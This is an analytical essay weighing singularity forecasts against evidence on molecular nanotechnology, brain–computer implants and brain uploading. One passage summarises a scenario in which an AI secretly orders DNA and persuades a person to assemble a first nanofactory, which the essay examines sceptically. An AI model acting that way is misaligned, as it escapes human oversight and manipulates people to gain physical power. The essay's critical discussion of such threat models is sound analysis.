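Even so, one tool would be far too slow to build anything large. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture* (2008), the British physicist Richard Jones put the number of atoms in a human cell at about 10¹⁴ and the number of cells in a pancreas at 80 billion or more. A tool that placed a million atoms per second would need about 250 billion years to build a pancreas, while about 90 trillion such tools could do it in a day. Drexler originally proposed an "assembler" that could build another assembler, so that 47 doublings would turn one into more than enough. He later preferred nanofactories, desktop machines in which fixed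 tools make small parts and conveyors bring them together into larger ones. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, earlier authors had considered separate stages of this process, but none had described a complete factory.

The singularity forecasts of the 1990s and 2000s depended on something like Drexler's machines to explain how clever software would change the physical world. A superintelligence can design a new machine in a second, but somebody still has to build it. Nanofactories would remove most of that delay, and would also supply nanobots that repair cells and computers far smaller than any chip. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to overcome disease, combat poverty, clean up the environment and extend life.

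### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were impossible. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his September 2001 article in Scientific American, says in its subheading that we will "never" see Drexler's robots.

Smalley argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom around the place where a bond forms, because all of those atoms are involved in the reaction. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into that space, which is about a nanometre wide. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* explains that this means an atom would bond to the manipulator and would not come off.

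Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters, as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He called the fingers a straw man. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, as do ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins. His proposed tools would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place.

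Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the nanobot would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. He also said that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing built that way could include steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler meant a dry chemistry as precise as that of enzymes, Smalley said, chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

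Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, and keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a particular reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose another reaction or another product. In the final letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He agreed that a robot arm would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list". He ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children with stories of self-replicating nanobots.

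Drexler won the argument about fingers because his proposal never included them. Smalley's point about water was too broad. Biochemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents, and manufacturers grow diamond and silicon crystals without water. But Drexler answered the question about reliable reactions with calculations from his own book, and in 2003 nobody had experimental results that could settle it.

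### Jones on heat, stickiness and soft machines

Jones objected instead that Drexler had borrowed his cogs, bearings and conveyors from large-scale engineering, where physics favours them. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he named three difficulties for a tiny submarine in the bloodstream. At that scale, water would behave like an extremely thick liquid, the submarine's surfaces would stick to whatever they touched, and random impacts from water molecules would constantly knock it about (Brownian motion).

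Brownian motion typically moves a sphere in water a distance of √(2*Dt*) along each axis in time *t*, where *D* = *kT*/(3π*ηd*). Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *η* the viscosity of the water and *d* the sphere's diameter. For a sphere 100 nanometres across in water at body temperature, *D* is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹² square metres per second. The sphere therefore typically moves about 3.6 micrometres along each axis in a second, or 36 times its own width.

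This makes steering hard but not impossible. A sphere one micrometre across moves only about its own width in a second, and bacteria of roughly that size can swim towards food.

Heat also shakes the parts inside a machine. An arm with stiffness *s* wobbles by about √(*kT*/*s*). At 10 newtons per metre, the wobble is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, so a stiff enough arm could hit the right atom. Jones accepts this calculation in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines, but doubts that it is sufficient, because the supports and every other moving part will wobble too.

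Living cells use the random motion of molecules instead of resisting it. This motion brings one candidate amino acid after another to a ribosome, which keeps the one that fits. Proteins fold into shape largely because water drives their oily parts together. Jones concluded that engineers who want nanobots should copy these soft, flexible machines, and that Drexler's rigid designs were the least likely to succeed.

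Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who both work on Drexler's approach, gave nine short answers in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008). Among other things, they said that a nanobot's gears would sit inside sealed housings, that coatings can stop proteins from sticking, and that some perfectly smooth surfaces slide over each other with almost no friction. Jones had written that 15 years of intense research had produced little. They replied that rigid nanomachines had received "zero years" of such research because nobody had funded it.

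The last answer is fair, so the slow progress before 2008 is weak evidence that the machines are impossible. The sealed housing is less convincing. A medical nanobot has to take in fuel and sense its surroundings, so its housing needs openings, and a few stray molecules of water or oxygen could ruin the reactive surfaces inside. Cells have pumps that select one kind of molecule, but Jones pointed out that these pumps let some of the wrong molecules through and need to be flexible to work.

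Jones objected to the dates forecast for Drexler's machines. He expected no transformation from them within the next century, and in a 2005 comment under his six challenges he called a 15-year timeline "simply not credible". That period ended in 2020. He never said that the machines break a law of physics. A subtitle for his 2008 article on the contents page of *IEEE Spectrum* made that claim, and the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* corrected it by quoting his book, where he says the opposite.

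### The National Research Council's verdict

At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, gave an independent opinion. Its chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (National Research Council, 2006) concludes that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate, efficiency or range of reactions that the manufacturing Drexler proposed might eventually achieve. The committee accepted that his arguments used established science, but found them hard to judge because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It recommended funding experiments that would do so.

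Both camps could quote the committee's conclusion, but it was a sensible response to the evidence of the time. The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and with studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, and the first satellite flew 54 years after his paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. A theoretical analysis can be sound in either case, so even a sound analysis of Drexler's machines doesn't show whether they will be built.

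The committee also roughly projected that if chipmakers kept halving the width of their smallest features every five years, they would be patterning surfaces at atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. Patterning the flat surface of a chip is a much easier problem than building a nanofactory.

### Placing atoms with a probe

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that flows between them. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface, a few degrees above absolute zero. Those atoms only rested on the metal, whereas a solid machine needs strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons.

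Probes can make such bonds without extreme cold. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues in Japan used the tip of an atomic force microscope to swap silicon atoms for tin atoms in a surface at room temperature, and wrote "Si" in about an hour and a half. This only partly addresses Jones's worries about thermal motion, because the microscope is large and heavy, and he doubted machines whose every part is tiny.

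The closest work to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by a banknote printer. *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (Henderson, 2019) describes CBN Nano's five-year, $220 million project to commercialize atomically precise manufacturing. The Government of Canada announced $40 million of that funding in *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). Freitas and Merkle are among the researchers.

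The company turned the microscope upside down. Instead of a needle, whose exact atomic shape is hard to control, it uses a flat silicon chip as the building site, and moves the chip over tall molecules that stand on a second piece of silicon. Each molecule is a tool with a pair of carbon atoms at its top and an iodine atom as a protective cap. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe the procedure, which they carried out at 4 kelvin:

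1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which exposes two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Knock the iodine off a tool with a higher voltage, away from the building site.
3. Line up the exposed carbon pair with the two silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero.
4. Push the chip and the tool together, 50 trillionths of a metre further each time, until they react.
5. Pull them apart. The carbon pair breaks away from the tool and bonds to both silicon atoms.

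The first carbon pair landed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. Placing a second pair beside it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Adding another pair on top of each, to make chains of four atoms, succeeded 92 and 84 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, all four would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

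This is good evidence against Smalley, because simple mechanical pushing in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, usually produced the reaction the researchers wanted. It is weaker evidence against his "very short list", because the reactions shown so far mainly add carbon pairs or remove hydrogen or silicon. The result also depended on preparing the site. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, pressed the same kind of tool against bare silicon, it left its carbon behind in only 54 per cent of attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead.

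They made use of that failure by replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and changing the tool's legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shaped trench about ten atoms in size. Even with no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could be nearly 2 per cent.

Blue and colleagues' results also give Jones some support. He had warned that surface atoms often rearrange themselves instead of staying where a designer puts them, and when Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind paired up in a new position. Jones also noted on his blog that cooling to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen only halves the size of thermal vibrations compared with room temperature.

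Progress has been quick lately. In December 2025, the company's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* still listed using several molecules in sequence at one place as a challenge. Five months later, Cowie and colleagues had done it nine times in one pattern.

But this is still very far from a nanobot. A solid diamond ball 100 nanometres across contains about 92 million carbon atoms, or 46 million pairs. At one pair a minute, a single tool would take 87 years to place them. To have an even chance of building a perfect ball without repairs, the tool would have to make fewer than one error in about 66 million steps. The best carbon step so far fails about once in 36. Engineers could repair mistakes or tolerate some of them, and Blue and colleagues did correct one by picking up a stray silicon atom. Even a perfect ball would have no motor or computer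 in it.

Other companies place atoms for narrower purposes. Zyvex Labs in Texas began selling a machine in 2022 that removes hydrogen from silicon in lines less than a nanometre wide. Silicon Quantum Computing in Sydney uses a related method to put phosphorus atoms into silicon, and reported a processor with 11 quantum bits in 2025. These uses give the field a commercial reason to get better at positioning atoms, which it lacked when Jones wrote, but they don't require a nanofactory.

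### DNA robots and designed proteins

The soft-materials route that Jones prefers has produced devices that do more. Strands of DNA stick to strands with matching letters, so researchers can design a set of strands that folds itself into a chosen shape. In 2017 Lulu Qian's group at Caltech built a robot from a single strand with two "feet" that walked at random over a board 58 nanometres wide. Each 6-nanometre step took about five minutes. The robot took a day to sort six molecules into two piles, and delivered about 80 per cent correctly. The following year a Munich group reported a much faster machine, a 25-nanometre arm that an electric field could swing within milliseconds.

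Self-assembly makes trillions of copies at once, which a probe cannot do, but the copies are imperfect. In 2018, Maximilian Strauss and colleagues checked individual strands in folded DNA structures and found that between 48 and 95 per cent were in place, with the lowest rates at the edges.

| Machine | Scale | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural ribosome | About 20 nanometres wide | 10 to 20 amino acids per second in bacteria | About 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
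| Caltech DNA robot | Steps of 6 nanometres | 5 minutes per step | About 1 delivery in 5 |
| Cowie and colleagues' carbon placement | Two atoms at a time | A fresh image after every small approach | 3 to 16 in 100 |
| Drexler's design | Molecular fragments | About a million steps per second | As rare as in a digital computer |

DNA devices have begun to show medical effects in animals. In 2024 researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden reported one that hides a cell-killing pattern of molecules until it reaches the acidic surroundings of a tumour. It reduced tumour growth in mice by up to 70 per cent. In 2025 a group led from Stuttgart used DNA "rafts" to reshape artificial cells and open channels in their walls. These are useful sub-microscopic robots in a loose sense, though each can do only the one or two things its shape allows.

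Work on designed proteins has advanced further. In 2022 South Korea approved a Covid vaccine built on a computer-designed protein particle. In 2024 an international group reported the Lawnmower, a bead covered in protein-cutting enzymes that moves across a surface at up to 80 nanometres per second by cutting the peptides beneath it. In 2025 David Baker's group in Seattle designed enzymes from scratch that break a common type of chemical bond.

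Drexler suggested starting with proteins in his first paper on the subject, in 1981, as a reader noted in a comment under *The hard limits of hard nanotech*. Protein machines would later help to build stiffer ones. So his disagreement with Jones is more about the later machines than about the first few years of work. Jones couldn't see how anyone would get from machines that need water to machines that water destroys. No one has yet made that transition in an experiment.

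### Whether superintelligence would supply the engineering

Many singularity forecasters reply that human progress doesn't matter because a superintelligence will do the remaining work. In 2022, Yudkowsky described how an AI could do this. It could work out which proteins would assemble themselves into a first crude nanofactory, email the DNA sequences to a firm that makes them to order, and persuade somebody to mix the results. The crude factory would then build a better one. The physicist who writes as titotal examined this scenario in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), with help from an experimenter in the field, and doubted that an AI could invent the technology quickly.

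The reply is stronger now than it was then. Very few people have worked on mechanosynthesis, so there may be a lot of easy progress left, and a superintelligence could put thousands of tireless researchers on it. Protein design is an encouraging precedent. In 2023 Baker's group introduced RFdiffusion, an AI program that designs proteins. About a fifth of its designs for proteins that bind a chosen target worked in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the previous rate. Laboratory work is also becoming more automated. In September 2026 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

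How much AI would speed up the work depends on what causes the delay. Suppose human engineers would need 40 years to develop a nanofactory, with 30 spent on thinking and design and 10 on waiting for experiments that depend on one another. An AI that did all the thinking and design instantly would still need 10 years. To go faster, it would have to learn more from each experiment, run many at once, or replace some with calculations.

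The Ottawa results show how reliable current calculations are. A simple comparison of bond strengths found that the carbon pair was bonded slightly more strongly to the tool than to the chip, which implied that the tool would keep the pair about half the time or slightly more. In practice, the tool released it more than nine times out of ten. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did predict the right product, but this was a single reaction between two known surfaces. A nanofactory would involve thousands of kinds of parts, with friction, leaks and wear that nobody has measured, so Szabo's objection to relying on simulation applies especially strongly there.

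Some of the missing information is also absent from the scientific literature. If nobody has observed how a rigid molecular gear wears out, even a system that had read and understood every paper could not find out by reading. It might be able to calculate the answer from quantum mechanics, whose equations are well understood but take an enormous amount of computation to solve exactly for large numbers of atoms. Or it might avoid the question with a cleverer design. Either would be a reason to expect much faster progress than the human rate, but neither would tell us when these machines would be built.

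The evidence so far suggests that superintelligence would make Drexler's machines considerably more likely this century, if they can work at all. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and shortened their development to ten years, nanofactories might exist in the late 2030s. They could follow within weeks only if nearly all the experiments were unnecessary, and no one has shown that for a technology this unfamiliar.

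### Forecasts that depend on molecular manufacturing

Jones conceded in the discussion of his post *Coming soon (or not)* that one could imagine a singularity without Drexler's nanotechnology. He attacked the nanotechnology because Kurzweil and others had made it central to their versions of the singularity. The forecasts differ considerably in how much they depend on it.

| Forecast | Need for Drexler's machines |
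|---|---|
| Kurzweil: devices that make almost any physical product, in the 2020s | Complete |
| Kurzweil: nanobots that connect brains to the cloud, in the 2030s | Needs working nanobots, though soft ones might do |
| Kurzweil: longevity escape velocity by about 2032 | None in principle, if drugs and gene editing are enough |
| Kurzweil: the singularity in 2045 | None for the growth of machine intelligence, but his merger of people and machines relies on nanobots |
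| Good and Vinge: machines that surpass human intelligence | None |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | None |

The forecast in the first row has three years left and will almost certainly fail, because arranging eighteen atoms in an X at the temperature of liquid helium is far from building a device that can make almost anything.

A rigid nanofactory that worked only in a cold vacuum might still be valuable. Jones thought its economic importance would be "virtually nil", but a commenter on his blog objected that a machine that mass-produced solar cells cheaply could pay for its own refrigeration. That seems right, provided the products work at ordinary temperatures. Chipmakers already run much of their production in vacuum. Such a factory would not help with nanobots, which have to operate in warm blood.

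Forecasts of rapid economic change need not depend on molecular manufacturing either. Ordinary robots could build more robots in ordinary factories, and if AI could direct all of the work, output could still accelerate under the growth models of Roodman and others. The pace would depend on how fast people and machines can mine copper, pour concrete and ship parts. A factory that copies itself in a year would be astonishing by present standards, but it would take 20 years to multiply a millionfold. Drexler's nanofactory was supposed to do that in weeks or less, and forecasts in which superintelligence remakes the physical world almost overnight still depend on something like it.

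## Joining brains to computers in the 2030s

In Kurzweil's forecast, the most important job for nanobots is to connect people's brains to computers. He predicts in his 2024 book that in the 2030s people will link the upper layers of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that does most of our abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. By then, he writes, the non-biological part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 many millions of times. He has given the 2030s as the date since at least 2013, when Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* quoted him describing devices the size of blood cells. In a later interview, quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he described them as "the size of molecules", which would be too small to hold a sensor, a power supply and a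 transmitter.

In Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil argues from evolution, crediting the growth of the neocortex two million years ago with giving us language, science and music. That growth had to stop because larger heads made birth too difficult. He expects an extension in the cloud to keep growing because the skull would not limit its size.

### Capillaries, power and signals

Even if engineers can build nanobots, getting them into position is hard. The brain's capillaries are about 5 to 8 micrometres wide, and red blood cells bend to squeeze through them in single file. A stiff device as large as a red blood cell would block the capillary if it anchored itself to the wall. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and the whole brain has roughly 600 kilometres of capillaries, so devices placed one per neuron would be at most 40 micrometres apart on average. They would have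 to be much smaller than blood cells. If each were one micrometre across, all 16 billion would have a combined volume smaller than a drop of water.

Researchers have begun testing ways to deliver electronics to the brain in animals. In 2023 researchers threaded flexible probes into blood vessels less than 100 micrometres wide in rats' brains. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The immune cells carried the devices from the bloodstream into an inflamed part of the brain, where infrared light from outside the head powered the devices to stimulate nearby neurons. This is the best evidence so far that electronics can enter the brain without surgery. But the devices went wherever there was inflammation, not to chosen neurons, and they could not record or transmit signals.

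Powering the nanobots is a harder problem. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers try to keep implants from warming it by more than a degree or two. If the nanobots could safely add 2 watts, each of the 16 billion would have about 125 trillionths of a watt. A good recording circuit in today's implants uses about a millionth of a watt per channel, which would add up to 16 kilowatts across all the nanobots. Shrinking the circuit doesn't solve this, because an amplifier needs a certain current to keep its own noise below the neuron's faint signal. A nanobot might work without an amplifier, for example by carrying a molecule that glows when the voltage changes, but then something else has to supply light and collect it through several millimetres of tissue.

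The amount of data is a smaller problem. If each neuron fires once a second on average, and recording the time of each pulse to the nearest millisecond takes about 10 bits, the cortex produces 160 billion bits per second. That is only a few hundred times what a fast home internet connection carries. The same number of devices would also have to send signals back to the right neurons at the right moments, and stimulating a neuron usually takes far more power than recording from it.

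### Brain–computer interfaces in late 2026

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people who received long-term implants in trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has increased the pace of implants. It had implanted its device in 12 people by September 2025 and had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Reuters. In November it reported more than 30 and said American regulators had approved a larger trial that could support an application to sell the device, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

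In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that "during the coming decade" simple brain–computer interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do. The number of people with Neuralink implants has doubled about every 11 months since September 2025. At that rate, it would reach a billion in about 2049.

The most thorough evidence of what an implant can do comes from one man with ALS, which paralysed him and took away his clear speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, recorded from 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he intends, and a language model turns these into words. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at 56 words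 per minute, compared with about 150 in natural conversation, and rated 92 per cent of the sentences at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself.

| System | Electrodes | Result | Longest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues' speech implant | 256 | 56 words per minute; cursor at 2.9 bits per second | Nearly 2 years |
| Neuralink | 1,024 | 40 words per minute; cursor at over 10 bits per second | Since January 2024 |
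| Utrecht implant on the surface of the brain | A handful | A brain-controlled "click" for choosing letters | 7.5 years |
| Touch implants in Pittsburgh and Chicago | 128 for stimulation | Sensations of touch in a paralysed hand | 10 years |

The Neuralink results are the company's own, as reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which puts ordinary mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits per second for a rival implant. The company tested it by playing sounds to sheep and identifying the sounds from their brain activity. This measures how much information the hardware can carry, but no person has used it to communicate at that speed.

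People may not be able to use much more bandwidth for output. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. If they are right, the best implants already let a paralysed person act about as fast as anyone else. That is valuable for patients, but it suggests that more electrodes in the motor cortex will not make a healthy person much faster.

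An implant's electrode count also overstates how many neurons it can reach. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes worked, and 39 per cent of the second recipient's. Arbaugh could still control a cursor well, because the neurons that plan a movement carry overlapping information and a decoder needs only a sample of them.

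### Signals written into the brain

Researchers can produce sensations of touch and vision by stimulating the brain, but only simple ones. Stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch makes paralysed people feel contact on their own hands. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), three men adjusted the stimulation until it suggested a particular object, such as a cat, a key or a slice of toast. They later identified the object from the sensation alone about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

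Surgeons in Chicago have placed a wireless implant in the visual cortex of a third blind patient. The developers compare the vision it provides to looking through the holes of a colander (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). The implant doesn't let anyone read or recognise a face. On 3 December, Musk said that Neuralink would soon implant Blindsight, its visual device, in a person for the first time (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

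Research on memory is closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, which helps form memories, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They then stimulated the same area with patterns based on each patient's successful trials, and scores rose by about a third. The stimulation strengthened memories patients were already forming, and nobody has used electrodes to put a new fact, skill or idea into a person's brain.

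### How long implants last and how safe they are

Some implants work for years. *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* includes recordings from a man's motor cortex nine years after his operation. Xing and colleagues describe five people whose implants stimulated touch sensations for 2 to 10 years. They experienced 53 sensations that continued after stimulation stopped. All were painless, and most lasted less than ten seconds. Over time, the electrodes needed more current to produce a sensation.

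In the BrainGate trials, which include the longest-running series of implants inside the cortex, 14 people had 68 device-related problems over about 33 person-years. About half were skin irritation around the wound or the socket in the scalp, which a fully implanted device would mostly avoid. Six were serious, or one for every 5.6 years of use. Someone who cannot speak or move may accept that risk, but a healthy person who wants a better memory probably should not.

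The best available evidence about devices in the brain's blood vessels comes from four people with an implant in a large vein. After a year, scans showed no blockage. But the patients took drugs to prevent clotting, and the vein is about a thousand times as wide as a capillary, so the result is only weak evidence that billions of devices wouldn't block the brain's smallest vessels.

Kurzweil said in 2024 that interfaces had fallen behind his schedule because of safety concerns. He suggested that computers might soon simulate the brain well enough for engineers to test devices without using living people. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker objects that engineers would need brain scans to build the simulation and would need the interfaces to get those scans. The problem is not completely circular, because animals and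 donated tissue also provide data, and a crude model could help engineers design a better device, which could then improve the model. But a safety test would have to include clotting, scarring and the immune response over many years, which a map of neurons does not contain.

### Extrapolating the number of recorded neurons

In *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. The table starts from 1,000 neurons recorded at once in a person in 2026, which is generous because it assumes that every electrode in a Neuralink device picks up a different neuron.

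| Neurons recorded at once | Doubling every 7.4 years | Doubling every 5 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2100 | 2076 | 2036 |
| 160 million (1% of the cortex) | 2154 | 2112 | 2043 |
| 16 billion (the whole cortex) | 2203 | 2146 | 2050 |

To cover the cortex by the end of 2039, the number would have to double every six and a half months. Covering one neuron in a hundred might be enough, since decoders for movement work with far fewer, but even that would take until the 2040s if the number doubled every year.

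In animals, microscopes have recorded more neurons than electrodes have. In 2021 a group at Rockefeller University recorded about a million neurons in a mouse whose neurons contained an added protein that glows when they are active. The researchers had replaced part of the mouse's skull with a window. Starting from that million, the slow trend would reach 16 billion neurons in the 2120s. However, the method cannot image much deeper than a millimetre, and most of the human cortex lies inside folds.

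Neuralink's own plans are far more ambitious. In 2025 the company said it aimed for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, up from 1,024 in 2024. That would mean doubling the number every ten months, and at that rate it would reach 16 billion in about 2045. The present design could not reach that number. It has 16 electrodes on each thread, so it would need a billion threads, or 5,000 for every square millimetre of cortex. If each were ten micrometres across, the threads would replace about 40 per cent of the tissue they passed through. This is a good argument for Kurzweil's idea of using the capillaries, which already reach every part of the brain. But his forecast therefore depends on a new technology, so past growth in the number of electrodes can neither support his date nor rule it out.

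### What a brain could do with a data centre

The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* questions whether anyone could think faster by connecting their brain to an AI system, since Kurzweil himself describes the processes inside such systems as very different from our own thought. The difference alone is not a serious obstacle. A cochlear implant produces signals unlike those of a healthy ear, yet most deaf adults who receive one learn to understand speech. In the other direction, a neural network can learn to translate brain activity into text.

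It is harder to see how anyone would train such a translator for abstract thought. Speech decoders learn from examples in which the researcher knows what the person tried to say, because a screen displayed the sentence. In 2025 a Stanford-led team extended this to imagined speech, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. But a half-formed idea about a proof has no agreed transcript, so nobody could check the network's translation against it. The system might learn by trial and error, with the person reporting whether a suggestion helped, but this would take a long time because human reports are slow.

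The evolutionary comparison has a related weakness. A child's neocortex wires itself together over years of growth, and all of it learns at once, whereas an adult who connected to the cloud would be adding a finished system to a finished brain. The connection might feel like having many more good ideas, or like having a very fast search engine. Nobody has added artificial cortex to an animal and made it more intelligent, so there is no evidence either way.

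"Many millions-fold" also refers to computing capacity rather than ability. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a brain, the computing capacity of a million brains would cost about $25 million per person in 2045 if prices keep falling at their recent rate. If the link between brain and cloud can carry only a little data, that person would be much like someone today who types questions to a large AI system.

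### Copying a brain into a computer

Kurzweil also said in 2024 that by 2045 it would be possible to "go inside the brain and capture everything in there", so that a non-biological copy could survive the person's death. Researchers call such a copy an upload, or a whole-brain emulation.

The methods that work today require a dead brain. Researchers preserve it, cut it into thousands of extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace every nerve fibre from one slice to the next. People then correct the tracing.

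- In 1986 researchers published the wiring of *C. elegans*, the worm with 302 neurons.
- In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Correcting it took an estimated 33 years of human work.
- In April 2025 the MICrONS project published one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. The images filled 1.6 million gigabytes. The team had also recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive and watching videos.
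- Later in 2025 another team released the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which includes the circuits that move the legs and wings.

Between the worm and the fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete brain map doubled about every 4.3 years. At that pace, a map of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be finished around 2107. A trend based on two maps is very weak, and AI could make the tracing much faster. But a human brain fills more than a million cubic millimetres, and images of it at the MICrONS resolution would take up about two trillion gigabytes.

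A wiring map is useful for some predictions. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the fly's brain from its wiring and the chemical signals each neuron was likely to use. They used the same simple electrical model for every neuron. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments. This is impressive for a model with so little detail, although it covers only a few reflexes and doesn't learn. In the mouse project, an AI model predicted how neurons would respond to videos it had not been trained on, but it learned this from recordings of neural activity, not from the wiring map.

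Nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does, although its wiring diagram has been available for forty years. A Chinese team (2024) simulated 136 of its neurons together with a body, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards food, but the researchers had to tune the strengths of the connections because the map does not show them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also release molecules that carry signals outside the mapped connections. Uploading a person would require this kind of information too, but it would have to come from a brain that can no longer respond to tests.

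### Koch's and Becker's objections

In *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, considered systems in which any group of parts might interact in its own way. The number of groups at least doubles with every added part, so faster experiments hardly help. He estimated that a complete analysis of a single synapse, the junction between two neurons, with its thousand or so kinds of protein, would take about 2,000 years, even if experiments doubled in speed every year. Koch also gave the best answer to this argument, which is that living things consist largely of modules whose parts interact mostly with one another. This removes most of the combinations. The fly simulation supports his answer, since it worked without modelling any proteins.

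His other argument concerns consciousness. In *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), Koch defends integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system and not on the program it runs. Just as a simulated black hole doesn't pull anything into the computer, on this theory a brain simulated on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, even if it talked exactly like the original. If the theory is right, people who upload themselves to ordinary computers will die and leave behind a convincing imitation. Critics usually reply that thinking may be more like arithmetic than like gravity, because a simulated calculation produces a real sum. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that behave identically. The person would never report a change, so it is hard to believe that experience would disappear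 along the way. Koch accepts that hardware built with the brain's own physical structure could be conscious. His theory is controversial, and experiments published in 2025 contradicted some predictions of both it and its main rival.

Becker criticizes the forecast on more practical grounds. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of non-invasive brain scanning was doubling every year, which would have made it about 500,000 times better by 2024. Becker says resolution had hardly improved since 2000. This slightly understates the progress, since a French scanner produced much sharper images in 2024, but each point in those images still covers hundreds of neurons.

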